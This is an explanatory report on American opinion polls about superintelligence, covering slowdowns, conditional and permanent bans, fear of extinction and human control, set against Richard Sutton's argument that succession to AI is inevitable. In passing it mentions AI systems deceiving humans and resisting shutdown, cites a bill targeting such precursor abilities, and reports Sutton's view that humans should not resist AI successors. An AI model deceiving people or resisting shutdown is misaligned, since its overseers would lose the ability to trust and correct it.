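# What opinion polls show about public attitudes to superintelligence and human replacement

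## Sutton's claim that humanity has no consensus, and what a poll can measure

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since 2023 pollsters, most of them in the United States, have asked the public whether companies should go ahead, slow down or stop, and whether people fear that AI will end humanity or replace it. Campaigners cite the answers as evidence that the public does not want superintelligence. The answers are also relevant to a dispute about whether public opinion on this matters.

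Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks that power will inevitably pass from humans to AI, in part because humanity has no consensus about how the world should be run. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. Whether a poll in which a large majority opposes building superintelligence is evidence against his claim about consensus depends on what he means by the word and what polls can measure.

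### Sutton's argument

Sutton made the argument in September 2025, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. It has four premises. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is "no consensus about how the world should be run". Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will continue past the human level to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable.

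The second and third premises are forecasts about science, and Sutton has not always expected them to come true soon. *Experience beats knowledge*, a NUS News article, reported a talk in Singapore in which he put superintelligent agents several decades away. The fourth is a generalisation about intelligence and power. Only the first concerns what people want or can do together, and the claim that the outcome is "inevitable" depends heavily on it. Someone could accept the other three as describing what happens if nobody intervenes, and still ask why humanity would not intervene before the third came true.

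Sutton's wording of the first premise combines two claims. He began by saying that there was no "government or organization" that could "arrange" matters, then broke off and started again with the sentence about consensus. The premise could therefore mean that people disagree about what should happen, or that no body can decide for humanity and enforce the decision. Either could be true without the other. Nearly everyone might want superintelligence left unbuilt while no institution could stop a determined company or state, or an authority might be powerful enough to stop the work while the public was evenly divided.

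Sutton's other statements support both readings. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), a report of a speech he gave that same month, lists "a lack of global consensus" as the first of his four tenets, which sounds like disagreement. So does his question to Patel about whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. But he also told Patel that most of humanity has little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, which is a point about power. He also doesn't regard the lack of a central authority as a defect to repair. *The future of AI*, the abstract of his talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommends avoiding centralised control based on fear and seeking "decentralized cooperation" instead.

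Polls can test Sutton's claim that people disagree, but not whether any government could enforce what people agree on. They are an imperfect test of the claim because "how the world should be run" covers religion, property, war and much else, while the polls ask about one technology. That mismatch could help Sutton's critics, since a prohibition on superintelligence would need agreement only on that point, and people who disagree about everything else might still share it. The polls are weaker evidence against Sutton because they sample American adults, while his claim is about humanity.

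Public opinion also matters by Sutton's own standards. Late in the interview he said that change ought to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. If he is right, it is worth knowing which changes people would choose, even if succession cannot be stopped. Patel accepted all four premises and pressed Sutton on which kinds of succession would be good.

### Succession, human replacement and lost jobs

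Sutton uses "succession" to mean power passing from humans to AI or to AI-augmented people. It need not involve anyone dying, and Sutton told Patel that it could turn out well or badly. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 panel in Toronto at which Sutton suggested that AI agents might one day assert their place as humanity's "successors" and that humans should not resist their rise. But in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast about Sutton's new company, an interviewer asked whether success would make humans irrelevant, and Sutton answered, "I don't think that's true at all."

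Human replacement is a narrower and darker idea. It means that humanity ends, or loses control over its future, and AI takes its place. People can react very differently to these two forms. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected AI to rule humanity permanently, and who preferred this to his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Succession can happen without either form if augmented humans end up with the power. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, similarly distinguishes people who would hand the world to AI as humanity's heir from people who want to become posthuman themselves, and thinks both groups are dangerous.

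Neither idea is the same as losing a job. A translator replaced by a machine still lives in a society that humans govern, but "replace" is the ordinary word for both, so a poll that doesn't explain it could be measuring either fear. A survey released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, separates the two. The polling firm's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), lists mass unemployment among the risks of "expert-level AI", meaning systems about as good as skilled professionals. It lists the replacement of human decision-making and human extinction separately, as risks of "superhuman AI", which the survey described to respondents as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks.

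### How a poll works

A pollster questions a sample of people and infers from their answers what the whole population thinks. The accuracy of that inference depends first on how people got into the sample. For a probability panel, the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, and invites the people reached that way to join. For an opt-in panel, people volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement or because a website pays for completed surveys.

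Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 test in which Pew gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three samples from probability panels, almost 30,000 adults in total. Pew checked the answers against 28 facts known from government data, such as how many people smoke. The probability panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who made no effort to answer truthfully and mostly ticked "Yes". In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, against 1% to 2% on the probability panels. The probability panels also overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who join panels tend to vote. Pew runs a probability panel itself, and the study checked facts,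 not attitudes to a technology that does not yet exist.

Pollsters still disagree about the merits of opt-in and randomly recruited surveys. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, a pollster's talk to colleagues, cites research that found signs of AI bots in 6% to nearly 20% of cases on most of the online panels it examined, and in 41% on one. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of survey, reply in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy either.

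Pollsters then weight the sample, whatever its source. If young men make up 10% of the population but only 5% of the respondents, the pollster counts each young man's answers twice. Weighting corrects for the traits the pollster has chosen, such as age, education and past vote, but not for traits nobody measured. For example, people who enjoy online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people.

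The margin of error measures only the chance variation between random samples. For a simple random sample of n respondents, the usual 95% margin on a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, and the 1.96 is there because about 95% of possible samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For the 2,000 adults in the Bryson Gillette survey, the formula gives 0.022, or 2.2 points, which is the margin the firm reports.

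The same formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), but the institute reports 4.2, probably because of weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends on fewer people than the sample size suggests, so the margin widens. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) gives enough detail to show the calculation. The online polling company questioned 1,145 people, for whom the plain formula gives 2.9 points. Its weights averaged one and had a standard deviation of 0.858. A standard approximation multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.858²), about 1.32, which gives the 3.8 points YouGov reports. By the same reasoning, a margin of 4.2 means that the AI Policy Institute's sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of 540 people. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample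 but reports the plain figure of 2.2, which is probably too small. If weighting widened its margin in the same proportion as in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's AI poll of summer 2026, from 2.7 points to 3.5, the true figure would be nearer 2.8.

Even the wider margin is doubtful for an opt-in sample, because the formula assumes that respondents were chosen at random, and they were not. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, allows such surveys to report a precision figure only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it (*Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute drew its voters from opt-in panels, so its 4.2-point margin is best taken as a rough guide, and a gap of a few points between two such polls is best treated as no difference.

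Wording can change a poll's result much more than sampling does. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The options offered matter as much. The AI Policy Institute used forced choices, in which respondents must pick between stated positions. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban data centres from their area. When the alternative came with safety standards, 38% chose the identically worded ban. Each figure measures preference for a ban over one particular alternative, so neither is the "real" level of support for a ban.

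Pollsters often use a simpler format, asking respondents whether they agree or disagree with a single statement. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias, so Pew recommends offering a choice between alternative statements. The AI Policy Institute nonetheless used the agree-or-disagree format for its three questions about keeping AI under human control. The problem is worse in opt-in panels if they also include people who tick "Yes" to everything.

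Because someone has to choose a poll's wording, AAPOR's rules require pollsters to name the sponsor and publish the exact questions, along with any earlier text that might have influenced the answers. The Bryson Gillette survey included substantial text of this kind. Before answering questions about "superhuman AI", respondents read that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and that critics warn of "extreme risks". The summary gives both sides, but respondents had just read it when they answered, and many Americans have never thought about the subject in those terms.

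### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released that survey together with a petition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. The petition, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

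The Statement would prohibit building superintelligence only until its conditions are met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition, on safety, better than the second, on public support. In the institute's press release (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), Bengio asked for the public to have "a much stronger say". The Statement goes somewhat further, because the prohibition would stand if the public refused superintelligence even after scientists agreed it was safe.

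Public opinion thus becomes part of the policy itself, so polling methods matter in practice. The Statement sets no threshold for "strong" and does not specify whose consent would count. A well-made national survey could show whether the condition holds if the public is Americans, but no American survey could if it is humanity. In either case, some authority would have to impose the prohibition and judge when to lift it, and on the second reading of Sutton's premise, no such authority exists for the whole world.

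## Whether superintelligence should be slowed, delayed until safe, or banned

Headlines about public opposition to superintelligence tend to merge three policies. A slowdown would have companies develop AI more slowly but still let them build superintelligence eventually. A conditional prohibition would forbid building it until its developers had shown that it was safe or controllable. A permanent ban would forbid it even then. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional prohibition, so a poll showing that most people want AI to slow down doesn't show that they support the Statement.

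Pollsters also ask about different bans. A ban on superintelligence would let companies keep improving their models up to some limit, while a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI would immediately halt most of the industry's research.

### The pace of development

Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI development more often than about bans, and their results are fairly similar. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, in which 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, gives 63%, 19% and 2% for the same three answers, with 16% unsure. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594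 people on web panels in March and found 57%, 26% and 2%. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters said "too quickly". The highest figure, 71%, comes from an Economist/YouGov poll that Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May.

The share choosing caution rises when the pollster offers no middle option. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll in which 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted speed, even if it led to mistakes. People who think the present pace is about right had to pick a side, and the mention of mistakes made speed less appealing. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that gave speed a better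 justification, staying ahead of countries like China, but 8 in 10 voters still preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 chose speed.

None of these questions was about superintelligence. A respondent who says that "AI" is moving too fast may be thinking of chatbots in schools or a nearby data centre, and that answer doesn't imply support for any particular policy.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. Although 77% chose either slowing or stopping, slowing down led by 17 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also reported that Americans want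 to slow development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac's "stop" option is a kind of conditional prohibition, but it covers all "powerful" AI and requires only that someone can evaluate the systems' safety, not that the systems are safe. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would prohibit superintelligence.

### The Future of Life Institute survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey asked about superintelligence using the term "superhuman AI". Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel.

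Respondents first read quite specific descriptions of the AI systems. The text on "expert-level AI" gave examples such as running a research project from start to finish or treating patients, and named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies working on such systems. The text on superhuman AI listed discoveries far beyond human researchers, solutions to problems that people have struggled with for centuries, systems that improve themselves, and strategic planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations".

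Bryson Gillette sorted people by how they thought each technology should be developed. For superhuman AI, 64% were "not bought in", meaning they thought it should never be developed, or only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controllable. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they would let it be developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% were "ambiguous".

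The 64% combines the 30% of respondents who said superhuman AI should never be built with the 34% who would wait for proof that it is safe. The survey therefore found a clear majority against building it now, but only a minority for a permanent ban. If scientists one day agreed that it was safe, the 34% who wanted to wait and the 16% who already supported building it would together make up half the sample.

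The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 17% of respondents would never allow expert-level AI and 40% would wait, a total of 57%. For superhuman AI, the total was only 7 points higher, at 64%, but the share who would never allow it was nearly double. The more powerful technology seems to have changed how strict a limit people wanted more than how many people wanted one.

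A second 64% figure in the same survey, easily confused with the first, is the share of respondents who supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Respondents rated several approaches and could support as many as they liked, so the results show which policies people find acceptable but not which one they would choose. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73% support, and regulation like that for pharmaceuticals got about the same. At least 37% of respondents must have supported both a pause and slow development (64 + 73 − 100), although companies cannot do both at once.

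People who work in AI and machine learning gave an even stranger combination of answers. Heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development. Some must have supported both, perhaps because they agreed with whatever was on the list.

The Future of Life Institute also says that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, but that figure counts people who want AI developed as quickly as possible. The 16% whom the polling firm classed as accepting development "under current conditions" is a better estimate of support for the status quo, because companies already develop AI through normal business processes.

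Many people who oppose building superhuman AI now still expect it to be built. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% of respondents expected companies to develop it and 23% expected something to prevent it. Given the share who opposed building it now, at least 31% must have opposed it while expecting, like Sutton, that it will arrive.

### What the knowledge test measured

The survey also tested what people knew about AI, and those with high scores were the most opposed to building superhuman AI under current conditions. 72% of them were against it, compared with 49% of those with low scores. About 480 people scored high and 300 scored low, so the 23-point gap is too large to be chance. The Future of Life Institute concludes that people who know more about AI see both its benefits and its risks and demand tighter safeguards.

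The test makes that conclusion less certain. Bryson Gillette gave people a list of things and asked which ones AI could already do, counting 12 to 16 correct answers as a high score and 7 or fewer as a low one. Some items were harmless, such as recommending films or translating. But respondents also scored points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half got the deception item right, and even fewer got the shutdown item right.

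Those answers may well be correct, but they are also reasons to fear superintelligence. Someone who has read about AI systems resisting shutdown will score higher on the test and be more likely to want development stopped. The score partly measures familiarity with the case for AI risk, so some of the gap would appear even if general knowledge of AI had no effect on opinion.

Self-reported knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Of the people who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI tools every day. Of those who opposed building it, 55% said they had basic knowledge or none. Self-assessment is unreliable, and supporters may overrate themselves or have jobs that depend on the technology. Still, the survey doesn't establish that learning more about AI makes people want to prohibit superhuman AI. Low scorers were also more often undecided,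 and even they opposed building it by 49% to 23%.

### Bans against standards

The Future of Life Institute's survey offered several positions at once. In the June 2026 poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), likely voters instead chose between three policies, two at a time. Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to prevent AI from evading human control or helping to make bioweapons. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing AI, until research had proved that such systems would be safe.

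Voters preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. They preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

Majority votes do not always produce a ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank the policies standards, ban, no regulation; a third rank them ban, no regulation, standards; and a third rank them no regulation, standards, ban. Standards then beat the ban, the ban beats no regulation, and no regulation beats standards, each by two to one. The AI Policy Institute results contain no such cycle, and the order is the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The main difference between the parties is the margin by which they preferred the ban to no regulation, which was 73% to 11% among Democrats and 56% to 24% among Republicans.

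At most 21% of people can have the ban as their first choice, because anyone who likes it best should choose it over standards, and only 21% did. So of the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation, at least 42 points came from people who would not choose it over standards. This supports the AI Policy Institute's view that support for the ban looks more like a rejection of having no regulation than a call for prohibition.

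Support for prohibiting superintelligence may be higher than the 21% who chose the ban in this question. That ban would have stopped every system more powerful than those of June 2026, including ones well short of superintelligence. The standards option was also very attractive, since it promised guardrails that keep AI under human control. It did not specify what would happen if nobody knew how to build them, so a voter who assumed that companies would then have to stop could choose standards as a conditional prohibition.

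82% of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they demonstrate that they can control it. At least 48% must have both agreed with that statement and chosen standards over the ban. Their answers are consistent if they would let companies build the next model under rules, but not a superintelligent one that nobody can control. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflates the 82%, and the statement mentions no downside. But the statement is closer to a prohibition on superintelligence than the "ban" option is.

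### The Sanders–Casar bill

Support for a ban was much higher in a poll about a bill in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and it became the most prominent American proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

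The following week, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported a poll by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress. Of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

The poll asked about the pause and the ban together, so it can't show how many people would support either one alone. It also came out about two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. A system that only matches people is closer to what Bryson Gillette called expert-level AI, which just 17% of respondents in that survey said should never be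 developed. Under the bill, individuals who broke the law could also go to prison for up to 20 years.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or modifying their own functions. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

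A third poll that autumn asked about superintelligence without mentioning a bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. This is lower than the 64% in 2025, but it doesn't show that opposition fell, because the 2025 survey sampled all adults and let people make their approval conditional on safety.

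| Poll | What it would stop | For how long | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI | Forever | Several, including waiting for proof of safety | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI | Until proven safe, or forever | Several, including going ahead | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Anything more powerful than current AI | Until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
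| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Anything more powerful than current AI | Until research proves it safe | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI smarter than humans | Until companies can demonstrate control | Disagreeing | 82% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for now advanced AI | Forever for superintelligence | Opposing the proposal | 68% |
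| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Powerful AI systems | Until their safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, and two others | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | Not stated | Not opposing it | 58% |

The 68% support for the Sanders–Casar proposal and the 21% support for the AI Policy Institute's ban can both be accurate. Opposing a bill in effect means choosing to leave things as they are, and in September 2026 the United States had no federal law requiring safety standards for advanced AI. The Data for Progress question therefore resembles the choice between a ban and no regulation, in which 63% chose the ban. When a question with almost the same wording offered mandatory standards as the alternative, support for that ban fell by 42 points, to 21%. The proposals also differ in what they would stop and for how long, but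 the different alternative is enough to explain most of the gap.

A member of Congress voting on the bill could reasonably cite the 68%, but the 21% would be more useful to a member deciding what kind of bill to write, because a law imposing standards would also be an option. Asking people to choose between a conditional prohibition on superintelligence and mandatory standards that let companies build it would best settle the matter, but nobody appears to have done so.

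### Whether the sponsor makes a difference

Large majorities already supported a ban in 2023. That year, the AI Policy Institute and the AIMS survey of attitudes to AI, run by a think tank called the Sentience Institute, each found about 63% in favour of banning AI smarter than humans. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites another AI Policy Institute poll, conducted with YouGov in August 2023, in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down. These results predate most of the polls in the table, but the questions have changed too much since then to show a trend.

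There is little sign that the sponsors of these polls skewed the results on the pace of AI development, although they often have a position to promote. The 72% from 2023 is almost the same as the 71% that The Economist and YouGov found in 2026, and Pew and AP-NORC, which do not campaign on AI risk, both found clear majorities for "too quickly". In an Ipsos poll that Public Citizen also cites, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Different wording and response options could account for the differences between these figures.

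In 2023 the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording, and it reports that YouGov's results were close to its own. This is some evidence that the institute's panels are not unusually worried about AI, although the institute reported the comparison itself and the test could not detect bias in the questions.

Polls on bans are harder to compare, because pollsters without a stake in the issue have seldom asked about them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a conditional prohibition, commissioned the survey that offered that option, and a progressive firm tested the progressives' bill. Quinnipiac offered a "stop" option, which 30% chose. That is far below the campaigners' best figures, but Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an alternative. The AI Policy Institute got an even lower figure, 21%, when it offered mandatory standards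 as an alternative. Sponsors probably influence results mostly through the alternatives they offer, which readers can check when the pollster publishes the full question.

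## What people say about extinction, human control and replacement

People who want superintelligence delayed or banned may have different reasons. Some are concerned that AI could end humanity, even if they think it unlikely, while others believe that it will. Some want humans to stay in charge whether or not lives are at stake, and some think it would be wrong for AI to replace humanity, even peacefully. Pollsters have often asked about the first three views, but they have hardly ever asked whether it would be right or wrong for AI to replace humanity, which is the question most relevant to Sutton's view that succession could turn out well.

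### Concern about extinction

YouGov has the longest series on the subject. It asks how concerned people are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question in the survey had quoted technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have primed people to worry. YouGov then ran a second survey of 1,000 people with that question moved later. This version listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and the share concerned was again 46%.

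YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) puts the share at 43% in November 2023, and MarketingProfs reports 36% for late 2024. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 37% for March 2025, and YouGov (2025) reports 43% for the end of June. The fall from 46% to 37% is too large to be chance. The later rise from 37% to 43% is less certain. Each 2025 survey has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is only slightly less than the 6-point rise.

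In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of respondents were concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat") about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Something can threaten humanity without ending it, so this result doesn't show that fear of extinction rose by 30 points in 15 months. Similarly mild wording drew similar numbers in August 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Undecided respondents explain less of the gap. In March 2025, 15% told YouGov they were not sure, and counting all of them as concerned would have raised the total to only 52%.

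Changes within YouGov's series are reasonable evidence of changes in opinion because the wording stayed the same, but the difference between YouGov's and Quinnipiac's results is not. In early 2026, 41% of people told YouGov they were concerned that technology of any kind would end the human race. This doesn't rule out a surge in concern about AI by then. Logically, the figure for any technology should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone, but people don't answer such questions logically, because naming a cause makes the danger easier to picture. In April 2023, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, yet 46% were concerned about extinction by AI and 66% about extinction by nuclear weapons.

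People also find AI less frightening when they have to compare it with other dangers. It came fifth of the nine causes in 2023, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked people in August of that year to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war.

Not everyone who fears for human survival is thinking of AI that acts on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Since 73% feared for human survival, at least 40% of respondents must have had that fear without choosing autonomous agents as the greater worry. Some of them may have been imagining a weapon designed with AI's help, which could kill everyone without AI replacing humanity.

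### Belief that AI will end humanity

People can think a catastrophe is likely without being concerned about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned that one would. For AI, the two figures were close, at 44% and 46%.

Far fewer people accept that superintelligence would certainly be fatal. In an Economist/YouGov poll of May and June 2026, 22% of respondents agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50% disagreed. YouGov did not tell respondents that the claim comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Majorities agreed with the four other statements in the set, two of which were adapted from Pope Leo XIV.

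YouGov's poll doesn't support its conclusion that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, because respondents were reacting to a statement that extinction is certain. Someone who puts the chance at one in three would be right to disagree with that statement and still have good reason to want superintelligence stopped. When a poll asked only whether extinction from AI was likely, 27% of voters said yes, as Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

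Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) describes an earlier Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, conducted that October, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. Other answers in the survey give reason to doubt that figure. Of the same adults, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. At least 24% must have said both (61 + 63 − 100). These two views are hard to reconcile, but they don't strictly contradict each other, since AI no smarter than people might still escape their control by being faster or more numerous.

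A comparison with YouGov's March 2025 survey raises a more serious problem. In that survey, 60% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Seven months later, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If "likely" means better than even odds, at least a fifth of the public would have had to change its mind, becoming more doubtful about AI while it was improving quickly. More plausibly, many people call an outcome "somewhat likely" when they can imagine it happening. Between 53% and 64% rated each of the five predictions in the Yahoo survey likely, whether it was hopeful or grim.

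People seem much less pessimistic when researchers ask for a number. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked two online samples of Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct within a century from any cause, and the median answer in both was 5% (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). The 53% in the Yahoo survey is probably the share who find destruction by AI conceivable.

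| Poll | What respondents were asked about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that it could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Android Central, October 2025 | Whether it is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern that it will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | Whether everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence | 22% |
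| YouGov, August 2025 | Whether it is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |

### Keeping humans in control

Support for human control is higher and steadier than fear of extinction. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. In the same set of questions, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 82% would not let companies build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control.

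All three questions use an agree-or-disagree format, so acquiescence bias probably inflates the figures, and all three leave out possible drawbacks, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. The institute also asked eight questions about federal oversight in which people either supported or opposed a proposal or chose between two approaches, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lower on these questions, as acquiescence bias would predict, but they cover different policies, so the difference doesn't measure the inflation.

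A rough calculation suggests that habitual agreement could have had a limited effect. Only 22% of YouGov's respondents agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone, so at most 22% could have been agreeing with everything. If the AI Policy Institute's sample contained the same share of such people, removing them would lower agreement from 82% to 77% (60 of the remaining 78 points), which is still a large majority.

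The drawbacks that poll questions leave out are harder to allow for. Quinnipiac did mention one, and 86% still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most people in that poll wanted development to slow down or stop anyway, so for them the delay was hardly a drawback.

The AP-NORC survey that Labow reports provides better evidence. It used a probability panel and asked people to rate the importance of several goals. About 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could call every goal important, so the result shows wide approval of human control but not what people would give up for it.

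Many people want humans to stay in control even though they don't fear extinction. In YouGov's March 2025 survey, 79% were concerned about a decline in human oversight of decision-making and 37% about the end of the human race, so at least 42% were concerned about oversight but not extinction.

However, Beliefnet reports that in one survey of young voters, 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, and 35% would let one control the world's largest militaries. The pollsters told respondents that the purpose of military control was to reduce deaths in war, which gave them a reason to say yes. Some young people may want to delegate decisions to AI and still be able to end the arrangement, since 74% of voters aged 18 to 34 in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted the off switch. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who favours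 "human control" wants humans to make the decisions.

### Whether replacement itself would be wrong

The Future of Life Institute's survey, conducted by Bryson Gillette, came closer to asking about replacement. It asked whether various risks were good or bad reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Among respondents, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason, and 65% said the same of the replacement of human decision-making. All six risks scored between 61% and 66%, so many respondents may have given each one the same rating. The similar scores for these two risks therefore may not mean that people think losing the power to decide is nearly as bad as dying out.

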